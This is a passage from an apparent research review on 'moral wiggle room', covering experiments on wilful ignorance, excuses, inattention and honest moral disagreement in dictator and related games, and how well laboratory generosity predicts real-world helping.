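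The average fall in altruism is less than half the 37 percentage points Dana and colleagues found, but the open version still overstates altruism in the hidden version by about two-fifths. This supports the critics of clear-cut tests on how much altruism to expect, and here neither the stakes nor the kind of participant can explain the difference. However, ambiguity isn't necessarily the most important thing a standard dictator game leaves out. In List's experiment, the option to take $1 halved the share of dictators who gave anything, without adding any ambiguity.

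Selective publication probably doesn't explain the effect. Eight of the 22 articles in the meta-analysis were unpublished, according to the British Psychological Society's site. In *Willful Ignorance*, Vu reports an earlier version of the analysis, which found no significant sign that results depended on whether a study had been published, whether participants were students, or which country they came from. But most participants were European or American, as Big Think notes, and they made one-off choices. Avoiding the same fact every week at work may be harder than not clicking a button once.

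Results also varied widely around the average. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies from the meta-analysis. The median was 44%, the same as in the original experiment.

Some of this variation comes from details that seem morally unimportant. In Grossman's 2014 study, ignorance was most common when people had to click to see the payoffs, less common when they had to choose whether to see them, and least common when they saw them unless they opted out. In another study, people were much less likely to stay ignorant when the choice of whether to look came on one screen and the choice of how to divide the money came on the next. Yet in Grossman's study, ignorance rates were almost the same with one screen as with two. Asking participants what they believed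 about other people also greatly reduced ignorance, and in pilot studies small changes in wording had large effects.

Grossman and Hua list studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some involving donations. They call wilful ignorance robust because many researchers have found it, which seems fair. But moving the payoff information from behind a button to the main screen may change behaviour as much as hiding it did. There is therefore no standard amount to subtract from the results of a clear-cut test to predict behaviour in an ambiguous setting.

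### Who changes their behaviour

Most of these experiments put different people in the open and hidden versions, so they show how the overall level of moral behaviour changes but not which people change. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) tested the same people in both. Participants divided money between themselves and a charity, once with all payoffs visible and once with the charity's payoff hidden unless they clicked a button. The table shows the share of participants who made each combination of choices.

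| | Prosocial when hidden | Selfish when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial when open | 61% | 17% |
| Selfish when open | 3% | 19% |

The share choosing prosocially fell from about 78% with open payoffs to 64% with hidden ones. The open version therefore overstated prosocial behaviour in the hidden version by about 14 points, but it predicted fairly well who would be generous. Of those who chose prosocially with open payoffs, 78% also did so with hidden ones, compared with 15% of those who had chosen selfishly. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.55, much higher than the correlations between refusing to redirect a trolley donation and refusing to lie or bribe.

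This result supports the view that clear-cut tests measure a real disposition. However, the two versions of the game were very similar, and predicting how people rank from one to the other is much easier than predicting how they rank in a different kind of choice in ordinary life. The button also had less effect on these participants than on most, since only 23% stayed ignorant about the charity's payment.

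A clear-cut test wrongly predicts prosocial behaviour from the 17% who were prosocial only in the open version, which is the error critics expect. Around a quarter of them looked at the charity's payment and still chose selfishly, so ignorance can't have been their excuse. Some people may just have been inconsistent, like the 3% who changed in the opposite direction. A shift of about the same size occurred when participants divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain themselves, which complicates the usual explanation that people stay ignorant so they can be selfish.

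### Favouring one's own party

Ambiguity can also change how much other features of a situation matter. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, recruited 1,698 Republicans and Democrats online just before the 2022 US midterm elections. Participants chose between $1.80 and $1.50 for themselves. When interests conflicted, taking the $1.80 left their partner with $0.30 instead of $1.50. Some participants knew which party their partner supported. The table shows the share who took the $1.80 when interests conflicted.

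| Partner | Payoffs open | Payoffs hidden | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same party | 19% | 52% | 32 |
| Party unknown | 28% | 49% | 22 |
| Opposing party | 40% | 61% | 21 |

With open payoffs, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to be selfish towards an opponent than towards a supporter of their own party. With hidden payoffs, about two-thirds of participants chose not to look at them, whoever their partner was, and the gap fell to under 10 points. The open version therefore predicted the direction of party favouritism correctly but overstated its size by a factor of two compared with when people had an excuse. Kessler and Vesterlund would expect this pattern.

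The evidence that selfishness increased overall is stronger than the evidence that it increased more towards members of a participant's own party. The regression comparing the increases towards own-party and other-party members implies a p-value of about 0.06. The difference also came entirely from Republicans, who became almost 40 points more selfish towards fellow Republicans when the payoffs were hidden, but only about 12 points more selfish towards Democrats. Democrats became about 27 points more selfish towards both.

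Robbett and colleagues argue that neutral laboratory games with clear incentives usually leave little room for excuses, whereas ambiguity is common in dealings outside the lab. If they are right, researchers who measured party favouritism only in an open game would overestimate both how well partisans treat people in ordinary life and how much better they treat their own side. The results show what happens when researchers add one particular excuse to a game, but not how often people have such an excuse elsewhere, or whether party loyalty matters more when people know each other and expect to meet again.

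### Games in which the excuse makes no difference

In a dictator game, the other player has done nothing for the dictator to repay. Van der Weele and colleagues thought people might be less ready to use an excuse when the other player had already treated them well or badly, so they added Dana's timer to two games in which the other player moves first, with 256 participants in Frankfurt.

In the first game, both players had 20 units of money. The first player could send 10 or 20 units to the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second player could then return enough to leave them both with equal amounts, or keep everything. In the second game, the first player could take money, and the second player could pay to punish the first. The timer made no significant difference to what second players did in either game. Only 2 of their 256 decisions ran out of time, whereas nearly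 a quarter of Dana's dictators had let the computer choose.

With 64 second players in each group, van der Weele and colleagues could easily have missed a 15-percentage-point change in how often people returned money. The timer results are more convincing, because people could have let the computer make the selfish choice for them by waiting a few seconds, and almost none did.

Arroyos-Calvera and Sofianos (2026), in *The Limits of Moral Wiggle Room*, also found no effect of ambiguity in public goods games. In two online studies, they varied whether players knew how much each contribution to the common pot would return to the group, and whether the uncertainty gave them an excuse for paying little or nothing. Neither average contributions nor the amount of free riding changed. They conclude that the standard game, in which players know the return, accurately captures how people cooperate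 under this kind of uncertainty.

That is about as good a result as a clear-cut test could have for a level prediction. It also suggests that the 15.6-point fall from the meta-analysis applies mainly to people deciding alone what happens to a stranger. A manager deciding whether to warn an unknown customer about a defect is in roughly that position, but a dictator-game experiment may overstate how readily two colleagues who have helped each other for years would exploit ambiguity.

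### Unknown odds and unclear evidence

In the hidden payoff game, people can remove the ambiguity whenever they like, which is impossible in many real decisions because nobody knows what will happen. Economists distinguish between risk, where people know the odds, and ambiguity in a narrower sense, where they don't.

Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, had dictators choose between a fairly equal division and an unfair one that was less generous and made the other player's payment depend on a lottery. Dictators chose the unfair division more often when the odds of the lottery were unknown than when they knew the other player had a 50% chance of winning. People usually dislike unknown odds, so if the dictators had felt the same about the other player's lottery, they should have chosen the unfair division less often when the odds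 were unknown.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), the effect disappeared when dictators first had to commit themselves to a view of unknown odds. People who had already treated unknown odds as bad when they had no reason to be biased could not easily treat them as good later. So the effect of ambiguity may depend on when it comes up in a decision, as well as how much of it there is.

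According to Muharam's bachelor's thesis, Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2020) did not find the same difference between known and unknown odds in a study of charitable giving. Known risks can also give people an excuse to act selfishly. Christine Exley (2016) had people choose between certain and risky payments to themselves or to a charity. When they did not have to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they treated risks to either payment much alike. When they did, they became more averse to risks that affected the charity and less averse to risks that affected themselves. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues cite this as a case in which people can act selfishly while appearing merely cautious or adventurous.

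Evidence can be ambiguous even when the rules and consequences are clear. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* (2015) describes an experiment in which Andrea Pittarello and colleagues showed people six dice on a screen and asked for the number on the die closest to a target. Participants who were paid more for reporting higher numbers gave the right number about 84% of the time, compared with about 90% for those paid for accuracy. The first group was especially likely to report the second-closest die when it showed a higher number than the closest one.

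The six-point difference is due to the incentive. Unlike the hidden payoff game, Pittarello and colleagues' second experiment varied how ambiguous the situation was, by moving the target. When the target was almost halfway between two dice, people with an incentive to report high numbers made more errors in their own favour than when one die was clearly closer. People who were paid for accuracy did not show this pattern, so difficulty in seeing which die was closer can't explain it by itself. Most answers were still correct, even though participants could have claimed a six every time.

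### Unclear norms

James Konow's experiment, which Spiekermann describes, made it unclear which norm of fairness applied. Pairs of participants each prepared ten letters, but the experimenters arbitrarily credited one person with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 to 45. The better-paid person then decided how to divide their joint earnings. An equal division seems fair because both had done the same work, but one could also argue that each should keep what they had earned.

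The deciders kept 59% on average. They then divided money between two strangers with the same pair of credits, and again gave more to the better-paid one, even though they had nothing to gain. Participants who made only this second decision divided the money equally. Some who had benefited from an unequal norm seem to have come to believe in it, although they may instead have sympathised with the stranger in their own position.

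Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez found a similar bias in a game where one player proposed how to split $10 and the other could accept or refuse. The proposer could offer an equal split, offer $2 and keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between the two. Nearly everyone agreed about the fairness of the first two options, but 81% of proposers thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51% of those receiving the offer.

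These experiments show that people's views about fairness shift in their own favour when there is more than one norm to choose from. They are weaker evidence of how much ambiguity changes behaviour. Konow's deciders gave away 41% of the money, more than people usually give in dictator games, perhaps because the other player had worked for it. To measure the effect of ambiguity, researchers would need a matching group who did the same work for the same sums but had only one plausible way to divide them.

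A situation may also be ambiguous only to the recipient. Ockenfels and Werner had 701 members of the public play a dictator game through a German newspaper's website, with either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide. Of those with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when the recipient would not know the total, compared with 2.6% when the recipient would. A gift of €500 would look like an equal split to a recipient who thought the total was €1,000. This is clear evidence that some people use ambiguity to make a small gift look fair, but the difference is about 5 people in 100.

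### A fall in the next room

People have to recognise an emergency before they can help. In 1972 Russell Clark and Larry Word staged an accident in which participants heard a maintenance man fall in a nearby room. Everyone went to help when he also cried out in pain, whether they were alone or in a group, but far fewer did when they heard only the fall.

This result supports the suspicion that fights caught on security cameras are a poor guide to less obvious emergencies. The effect is also much larger than the average in the hidden payoff experiments, and people had no money to gain by staying put. But a cry of pain is a moving appeal for help as well as evidence of an injury, so some of the people who heard only the crash might have stayed where they were even if a sign had told them that the man was hurt. And if they honestly believed he was fine, their failure to help doesn't show that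 they cared less about him.

### What remains untested

Researchers have tested some of the four kinds of ambiguity far more thoroughly than others.

| What is unclear | How researchers have tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, when people can easily check | Payoffs hidden behind a button | 15.6 points fewer altruistic choices on average |
| Consequences, when people can't check | Unknown odds or uncertain returns | More unfair choices by dictators, but no change in public goods games |
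| Which norm applies | Arbitrary wages, coin tosses | Self-serving views of fairness, with no clear estimate of the effect on behaviour |
| Who is responsible | A timer, or several dictators | Fewer fair choices by dictators, but no detectable change when people were returning a favour or punishing |
| Whether there is a moral issue | A fall with or without a cry of pain | Far less helping without the cry |

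The last row has the least evidence and bears most directly on cases like the GM ignition switch. The standard hidden payoff game adds little evidence here. The experimenter tells participants that another person's payment depends on their choice and gives them a button that reveals how. Someone who doesn't click may be avoiding a moral problem or not paying attention, but the experimenter has already pointed out where the problem might be. Gioia had no comparable prompt at Ford, where he did not know that the crash tests existed.

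Researchers could test this more directly by giving participants an ordinary task, such as reviewing a stack of invoices, in which approving one invoice would harm somebody. One group would see the harm stated on the invoice, and another would have to infer it from two documents. Nobody would mention ethics to either group. Afterwards, researchers could ask participants what they had noticed, to separate those who missed the harm from those who saw it and approved the invoice anyway.

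It is also unclear how different kinds of ambiguity combine. GM engineers faced uncertain evidence, scattered responsibility and a misleading label at once, over several years. The effects might add up, or any one of these might be enough of an excuse, in which case removing only one would achieve little. Comparing existing experiments can't settle this, because researchers have used the term "moral wiggle room" for everything from hidden payoffs to any kind of self-justification, as Fahrenwaldt and colleagues complain. A single large experiment could instead randomly assign people to versions with hidden payoffs, a timer, or both.

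## Why ambiguity lowers moral behaviour: excuses, inattention or honest doubt

Someone who leaves the other player's payoffs hidden and takes the extra dollar may want an excuse to be selfish, may have clicked through without thinking, or may honestly believe that taking the dollar is fine. A basic hidden-payoff experiment can't distinguish these explanations, although each implies something different about clear-cut tests.

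Researchers can tell excuses, inattention and honest doubt apart by changing other features of the experiment. People who want an excuse should look at the available information more readily once ignorance no longer benefits them. That change should make little difference to people who are just inattentive. People who honestly disagree about what is right should still disagree after thinking about the question with no money at stake.

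### Looking good to oneself

If the excuse explanation is right, dictators would have to be making excuses to themselves, because nobody else in these experiments learns whether they looked. It is puzzling that such an excuse could work when they know that they chose not to look. *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013; final version *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, 2017) showed how it could.

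Their model assumes that people don't fully know their own motives. They judge themselves by what they did, much as they would judge a stranger, which economists call self-signalling. A person's utility is

U = a(θW − c) − kI + µE[θ]

Here a is 1 if the person helps and 0 if not, θ is how much they care about others, W is the benefit of helping and c is what they give up by helping. I is 1 if they look at the information first, and k is what they give up by looking. E[θ] is how much they conclude, from their own behaviour, that they care about others, and µ is how much that conclusion matters to them.

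In a made-up example, helping costs $10 and has an even chance of doing any good. People can look for free to find out whether it would. A third of people are selfish. They place no value on helping and don't care about their self-image, but they look out of curiosity. Another third are moderate and value useful help at $6, and the rest are generous and value it at $12. For moderate and generous people, self-image is worth half the average value that everyone who acts as they do places on helping.

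| What the person does | Who does this | Average value placed on helping | Worth to self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and helps | Generous people | $12 | $6 |
| Looks and finds that help would be useless | Generous and selfish people | $6 | $3 |
| Doesn't look or help | Moderate people | $6 | $3 |
| Looks and refuses useful help | Selfish people | $0 | $0 |

A moderate person who doesn't look gets $3. If she looks and learns that help would be useful, she helps, because helping leaves her with $2 (6 − 10 + 6) and refusing leaves her with nothing. If she learns that help would be useless, she gets $3. Looking is worth $2.50 on average, so she prefers not to look. She can then tell herself, correctly, that she would have helped if she had known.

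In an open version, everyone knows that help would be useful. Moderate and generous people both help, so helping is worth $4.50 to their self-image. A moderate person gains 6 − 10 + 4.50 = $0.50 by helping and nothing by refusing. Two-thirds of people therefore help, compared with one-third in the hidden version when help would be useful.

With the same numbers, the model also allows an outcome in which people assume that only selfish people avoid looking. Staying ignorant then does nothing for anyone's self-image, so moderate people look. In the model, an excuse can work even when people know they chose it, but experiments are needed to test whether this happens in practice.

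In their main test, Grossman and van der Weele varied when dictators at the University of California, Santa Barbara, could look at the other player's payoffs. Some could look before choosing, as in the original game. Others had to state what they would do in each case, and could then find out which case was real. If dictators cared only about how much money each player got, more of them should have looked when they could do so before choosing, because the information was useful then. Instead, 54% of those who could look before choosing stayed ignorant, compared with 26% of those who could look only afterwards (p = 0.013, one-tailed).

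This is good evidence that dictators use ignorance as an excuse, because those who had already committed to a choice could no longer use it to avoid a hard one. Of the 17 who took the extra dollar in both cases, 71% still looked, which supports the assumption that selfish people are curious. However, stating a choice for each case also made dictators think about both sets of payoffs, so some of the difference may be due to attention.

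Excuses also help explain a result in van der Weele (2014), *Inconvenient Truths*. More people stayed ignorant when the fair option cost them more, but the size of the other person's potential benefit had little effect. An excuse is more useful when fairness costs more, whereas someone who simply overlooked the button would have no reason to respond to that cost.

### Paying not to know

A stricter test is whether people will give up money to stay ignorant. In a second experiment in Frankfurt, Grossman and van der Weele charged some dictators €0.50 for not looking, and 12% paid. That was only about four people (95% confidence interval: 4% to 28%), but people who cared only about the final payments would never pay to know less.

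Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022), in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, measured this demand for ignorance with more than 1,500 participants. Each had an envelope that was equally likely to be empty or to contain a $10 donation to the Malaria Consortium, a charity. They chose between the envelope and $2.50 for themselves, and could open the envelope before deciding. The researchers varied the price of opening it from a $2 charge to a $2 reward.

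Their model is simpler than the self-signalling one. Refusing a donation that someone knows is in the envelope feels bad, which makes the $2.50 worth less to him. Suppose it is then worth only $1.50, and he values making the donation at $1. If he leaves the envelope closed, he takes the cash and it is worth the full $2.50. If he opens it, he still takes the cash, which is worth $2.50 when the envelope is empty and $1.50 when it is full, or $2 on average. He should therefore be willing to pay up to 50 cents to keep it closed.

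In an earlier version of the paper, Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) report that participants, on average, paid to leave the donation envelope closed. Most paid to open the envelope when it might instead contain money for themselves. A general dislike of extra information therefore can't explain why they avoided opening the donation envelope.

Small incentives reduced ignorance by 33 to 41 percentage points across the two experiments. That doesn't necessarily support the excuse explanation, because someone who doesn't care about malaria would also open the envelope for a small reward and leave it closed to avoid a small charge. People's willingness to pay for ignorance is better evidence for that explanation, although the effect of the incentives suggests that many would give up an excuse for a small sum.

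More than 70% of participants thought it was morally appropriate to look in the envelope, but telling people about this norm did not significantly increase how many opened it. A message that it was inappropriate to stay ignorant and take the cash did increase donations. Weak evidence suggested that this message made selfish participants less likely to look. If a message makes refusing to donate feel worse, people who intend to refuse have more reason not to look.

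About a week later, Serra-Garcia and Szech offered the same people a video about industrial livestock farming before a quiz that rewarded correct answers. Those who had left the envelope closed were more likely to skip the video. This suggests that avoiding moral information is partly a lasting trait, which a clear-cut dictator game would not measure. But some people might have skipped both because they dislike spending extra time on online studies.

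### People who just don't look

To estimate how often people use ignorance as an excuse, researchers need to know how many would stay ignorant even if they had nothing to excuse. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured this in six studies with 6,421 participants. In their control version of the hidden payoff game, the money that would normally go to the person choosing went to another participant. People who wanted to appear fair could then check the payoffs and choose the fair option without losing money themselves. The table shows the results from one study.

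| Who received the two payments | Share who did not look |
|---|---|
| The chooser and another participant | 65% |
| Two other participants | 56% |
| The chooser received both | 55% |
| The chooser and another participant, with a compulsory choice of whether to look | 21% |

Comparing the first two rows, Exley and Kessler attribute only 14% of the ignorance in this study to concern about image. Across all six studies, the figure ranged from 14% to 34% and was highest among students in a laboratory. Earlier researchers had often compared the share of people who stayed ignorant with the share who were selfish when the payoffs were visible. That method would have produced estimates of 40% to 56% in the five studies where Exley and Kessler could apply it.

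The participants in the third row had no other person to treat unfairly. Choosing the usual selfish option without looking paid them 90 cents on average, while looking and then taking the better option paid $1.05. More than half still didn't look, which is hard to explain as anything but inattention, confusion or laziness.

The fourth row is less clear, since ignorance may be a weaker excuse when people have to choose it actively. But a compulsory choice also reduced ignorance from 45% to 20% in a version where nobody needed an excuse, because two other participants received the money and their interests didn't conflict. Participants weren't indifferent to other people, since more than 90% chose what was best for the other player when Exley and Kessler showed them the payoffs in versions without a conflict of interest.

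Exley and Kessler considered whether people might pay less attention when none of the money was theirs, which would make the control version overstate ordinary inattention and understate excuses. The version in which choosers received both payments helps to rule this out, because they had more to gain by paying attention but remained ignorant at nearly the same rate. Ordinary ignorance also persisted when the stakes were ten times higher in another study. Exley and Kessler warn against reading too much into the exact percentages, which varied between studies.

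Grossman and van der Weele's experiment points to a larger role for excuses. If the 26% who didn't look after choosing were simply uninterested, lack of interest would explain only about half of the 54% who didn't look beforehand. The two methods differ, and the Santa Barbara experiment was much smaller. But together the results suggest that excuses and inattention both matter, and that their relative importance depends on the people and how the screen presents the choice.

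In *Information avoidance* (Momsen and Ohndorf, 2023), participants chose between options that combined a payment to themselves with a donation to a Covid-19 fund. The researchers hid one amount, both or neither. Here too, some people avoided information in ways that served their own interests, while others avoided it in ways that favoured the charity. Republican voters tended towards the first and Democratic voters towards the second.

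*Expressive voting versus information avoidance* reports a related experiment on climate change, in which people who chose to look at the information were less selfish than those who had all of it from the start. If people had failed to look at random, the two groups should have been about equally selfish. The difference counts against inattention as the main explanation, but it doesn't prove that those who didn't look wanted an excuse, because someone who has already decided to take the money has little reason to look.

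The self-signalling model has also clearly failed one test. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* examined it online with charitable donations and found neither wilful ignorance nor fewer prosocial choices when information was incomplete.

### Mistakes that happen to pay

Confusion can be an excuse for selfishness. A person splitting a restaurant bill might add it up carelessly when the error is in their favour and check it twice when it isn't. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) tested whether people make more mistakes when the mistakes help justify selfishness. The working-paper version reports three sets of experiments with 5,432 participants.

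In the simplest experiment, people chose between money for themselves and a donation shown as a list of amounts to add up. Adding a zero to the list made them about 6 percentage points less likely to choose the donation, even though the total was the same. The extra zero had no such effect when the choice was between two charities. So people were able to add zero correctly, and the extra amount confused them only when they could gain money from the mistake.

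Exley and Kessler use this comparison to separate self-serving mistakes from ordinary ones. They keep the calculation the same but remove the chance to gain. The mistakes that then disappear had a selfish motive, and the rest are ordinary. The same method works for harder problems, including correlation neglect, where people treat repeated information as independent evidence. Selfish motives made people more prone to this error in some cases and less prone in others. They had a similar effect on anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first number one sees. Quartz describes participants who were more likely to anchor when they gained from it.

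In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister reproduced all the published results from the original data and code. Missing data on individual participants limited their checks of how well the results hold up under other methods of analysis.

These experiments make it harder to separate people who make excuses from people who don't pay attention. An employee may honestly misread a confusing expenses form, but would have read it more carefully if the mistake had cost them money. Asking afterwards whether they noticed the mistake wouldn't reveal this, because they would truthfully say no.

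### Disagreement about what is right

Honest doubt needs a different kind of test, because people can know all the facts and still disagree about what they ought to do. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, studied this in Bonn with 320 people in the dictator role. Each made 36 choices about whether to give up 10 tokens, worth 10 cents, to change the other player's payment. Giving up the tokens raised that payment in some choices and lowered it in others.

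| | Dictator gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: keep the tokens | 110 | 120 |
| First choice: give up 10 | 100 | 204 |
| Second choice: keep the tokens | 90 | 180 |
| Second choice: give up 10 | 80 | 96 |

Someone who wants to maximise the players' total tokens would give up 10 tokens in the first choice but not in the second. Someone who wants equality would keep the tokens in the first choice and pay to destroy 84 of the other player's tokens in the second. A third ideal, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is to make the poorer player as well off as possible. Like selfishness, it favours keeping the tokens in both of these choices, but it favours giving when the dictator is the richer player.

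Before the game, Kurschilgen asked some participants which option was morally right in each of the 36 cases. They didn't yet know whether they would be dictators or recipients, so they had no clear reason to bend their views in their own favour. Among those who became dictators, 47% leaned towards the largest total, 18% towards equality and 18% towards Rawls's ideal. Another 14% thought it was right to be selfish.

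Answering these questions made people less selfish. On Kurschilgen's measure, the average sacrifice rose from 37 tokens to 71. But their choices also moved further apart, and the measure of polarisation rose from 33 to 44. Showing participants how earlier dictators had chosen did not significantly reduce either effect. Men moved towards larger totals, while women moved towards equality.

Kurschilgen had predicted this with a model in which people compromise between their own interests, what others do and their moral ideal. In a simplified version that leaves out what others do, the selfish choice is 0 and two people's ideals are −10 and +10. If each gives their ideal a weight of a quarter, they choose −2.5 and +2.5, which are 5 apart. If thinking about morality raises that weight to a half, they choose −5 and +5, which are 10 apart, because the selfish choice they share now has less weight.

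The increase in polarisation is good evidence of honest disagreement, because people who only wanted an excuse would have had little reason to pay for opposite ideals. The increase in sacrifice has other explanations. The questions may have drawn attention to a moral issue people had overlooked, or made it harder for them to excuse selfishness. Dictators also saw their earlier answers on screen as they played, and may have wanted to be consistent. Kurschilgen analysed only the dictators whose own choices were consistent, about five in six, which may have excluded some of the most unsure people.

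### What a clear-cut test gets wrong in each case

Suppose 70 of 100 people share in a clear-cut test, but only 40 share in an ambiguous setting. The table shows how many would share in the ambiguous setting after two possible changes, if a single explanation accounted for the whole drop.

| Reason for the drop | Someone offers them the facts | Someone tells them the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Excuses | 40 | 70 |
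| Inattention | 70 | 70 |
| Honest doubt about what is right | 40 | 40 |

If people mostly use ambiguity as an excuse, the clear-cut test overstates moral motivation. Thirty of the 70 share only because the experimenter has told them something they would rather not know. The test may still predict how they act when a colleague or journalist confronts them with the facts, but they are unlikely to seek out those facts themselves.

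If inattention is the main cause, the test measures motivation well but doesn't measure whether people notice the chance to share. All 70 care enough to share, but 30 of them miss the chance, so the test would be a poor guide to which of the 70 will share. Exley and Kessler's results suggest that inattention is a large part of the problem in hidden payoff games, and people probably miss more when there is no button.

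If honest doubt is the main cause, the "moral" answer in the test partly reflected the experimenter's own standard. A researcher who measured morality by how much people gave away would count Kurschilgen's egalitarians as spiteful whenever they paid to reduce the other player's money. The 30 people who stop sharing may also be following a different standard that the test ruled out. Kurschilgen avoided this problem by comparing people's choices with their own stated ideals. Their choices with real money were still 37 tokens closer to pure selfishness than the choices they had called right.

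## How well laboratory choices match behaviour outside the laboratory

Researchers can check directly whether laboratory choices match behaviour outside the laboratory by observing the same people when they don't know anyone is studying them. They have done this most often with generosity, comparing what people give in a game with how they give or help elsewhere.

### Classroom gifts and donation records

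Students at the University of Zurich renewed their registration every semester on a form with two boxes. Ticking one gave 7 Swiss francs (CHF) to a fund that offered cheap loans to students in financial difficulty, and ticking the other gave CHF 5 to a fund for foreign students. Benz and Meier (2008), in *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?*, asked students at the end of lectures to divide money between themselves and these two funds. In a second experiment, other students divided money between themselves and two Swiss charities, which the researchers picked at random afterwards. Benz and Meier then compared the choices with the students' registration forms from the four semesters before the experiments and the four after. The students did not know about this comparison.

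| | Same two funds | Unrelated charities |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 99 | 83 |
| Money to divide | CHF 12 | CHF 18 |
| Average gift in class | CHF 9.46 | CHF 11.65 |
| Gift by students who had never ticked a box | CHF 8.00 | CHF 8.90 |
| Gift by students who had always ticked both | CHF 10.50 | CHF 12.90 |
| Correlation with earlier donations | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with later donations | 0.40 | 0.25 |

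The first group donated an average of CHF 9.07 a semester before the experiment and CHF 9.55 afterwards, so the classroom average of CHF 9.46 predicted the level of their giving very well. This was partly because two errors cancelled out, as students who had never ticked a box gave away two-thirds of the money in class and those who had always ticked both boxes kept some of it.

Levitt and List would expect the first group's generosity, but that group contained only about 11 students. Students could also give only the full amount or nothing to each fund on the form, whereas in class they could give any amount in steps of half a franc. Someone who thought CHF 3 was about right would have looked stingy on the form and fairly generous in class.

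The correlations are modest, and unreliable field data can't be the main reason, because students' decisions in different semesters correlated with each other at about 0.8. The forms therefore measured something stable, even if it was partly a habit of ticking boxes. The single choice in class was probably a noisier measure. Benz and Meier consider their correlations rather strong by the standards of psychology, where studies have seldom found correlations above 0.3 between a person's behaviour in different situations. But the first experiment was about as favourable a test as a researcher could design, because the same students gave similar sums to the same funds in both settings.

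### Seven games and five chances to help

Most studies of this kind compare one game with one behaviour outside the laboratory, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez compared several games with several behaviours. Their participants came to the laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done each of 20 helpful things, such as carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played seven games, all versions of four standard ones.

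| Game | What the players decided |
|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of £10 to give to another player |
| Ultimatum | How to split £10 with another player, or whether to accept a split when refusing it left both with nothing |
| Trust | How much of £10 to send to another player, who received three times as much, or how much of that to send back |
| Public goods | How much of £10 to pay into a fund that the researchers doubled and divided among four players |

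On the third day, participants did an unrelated task. On their way out, they encountered one of five situations the researchers had staged, such as a request to help carry boxes or to give to charity.

The games involved eight kinds of decision, which makes 40 possible correlations with the five situations. According to LSE, only one was statistically significant. If the games and the situations had been unrelated, about two would have been significant by chance. None was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The games were also poor at explaining how helpful participants said they had been in the past.

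The study is good evidence against strong links between the games and everyday helpfulness, but much weaker evidence against small ones. Each participant encountered only one of the five situations, and only half of them made some of the decisions, so each correlation uses only a fraction of the sample. Suppose each one was based on 50 people. A true correlation of 0.4, the highest that Benz and Meier found, would then be significant about four times in five, so if links that strong were common, the study should have found many of them. A true correlation of 0.14 would be significant only about one time in six. That would still produce six or seven significant results out of 40 on average, but the same people contributed to many of the correlations, so many of them could easily have come out low together.

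### What a correlation of 0.14 means

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also pooled results from other studies. Only 39.7% of the correlations between games and field behaviour were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14, as Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*.

A correlation of 0.14 means that a straight-line relation between the two measures accounts for about 2% (0.14²) of the variation in either one. If half of a group help in some real situation, about 57% of the half who were more generous in a game would help, compared with 43% of the others. An employer who used the game to choose the more helpful of two applicants would do only slightly better than by choosing at random.

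The average of 0.14 could be too high or too low. In an earlier version of their paper, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez reported that 7 of 26 studies had found significant correlations, 5 had found none, and 14 had mixed results. They warn that journals tend to prefer positive results, and that a negative result is hard to defend because critics can say the game was never meant to represent that situation. This could make the average too high, but noise in single choices makes real links look weaker than they are.

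The field behaviours in this literature also vary widely. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla quote a list that includes fishing for shrimps, drinking beer and registering library books. An average across such different behaviours is a poor guide to how well a particular game predicts a particular behaviour, and some games have predicted some behaviours better than others. In a study by Dean Karlan that Benz and Meier describe, borrowers in Peru who were more trustworthy in a trust game were more likely to repay a loan a year later, but how much they contributed in a public goods game did not predict repayment.

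### Dictators who don't know they are in a game

Other researchers have moved the dictator game out of the laboratory. In Winking and Mizer's version, nobody shared a windfall with a stranger. By contrast, Jan Stoop (2014) found that people who did not know they were in an experiment behaved about as well as people who made a comparable choice in a laboratory. His study used envelopes of money that seemed to have gone to the wrong address.

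The two studies differ in whose money it was. The people in Winking and Mizer's study had been given something that was theirs to keep, so keeping all of it was ungenerous at worst. In Stoop's study, the money was in a letter addressed to someone else, so keeping it was close to theft. Stoop's study may therefore measure honesty as much as generosity. The third view would predict this contrast, since people should be readier to keep a windfall than someone else's property.

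Neither study shows whether people who behave well in the laboratory also behave well outside it. Wang and Navarro-Martinez point out that Stoop designed laboratory games to match a field setting but did not observe the same participants in both. Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner (2013) did so by sending apparently misdirected letters containing money to people who had earlier played a dictator game. Those who had given something in the game returned the letters more often than those who had given nothing. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez nevertheless class this study among those with mixed results. Returning a letter also takes some effort, so a generous but disorganised person could fail to return it and appear dishonest.

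### Does a closer match improve prediction?

One explanation for weak correlations is that researchers have compared games with the wrong situations. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla asked 89 people on the mailing list of the Economic Science Association, an organisation for experimental economists, which real situations they thought were closely related to each game. Charity made up 48% of the answers for the dictator game, compared with 15% for social and household matters. For the ultimatum game, the most common answer was negotiation.

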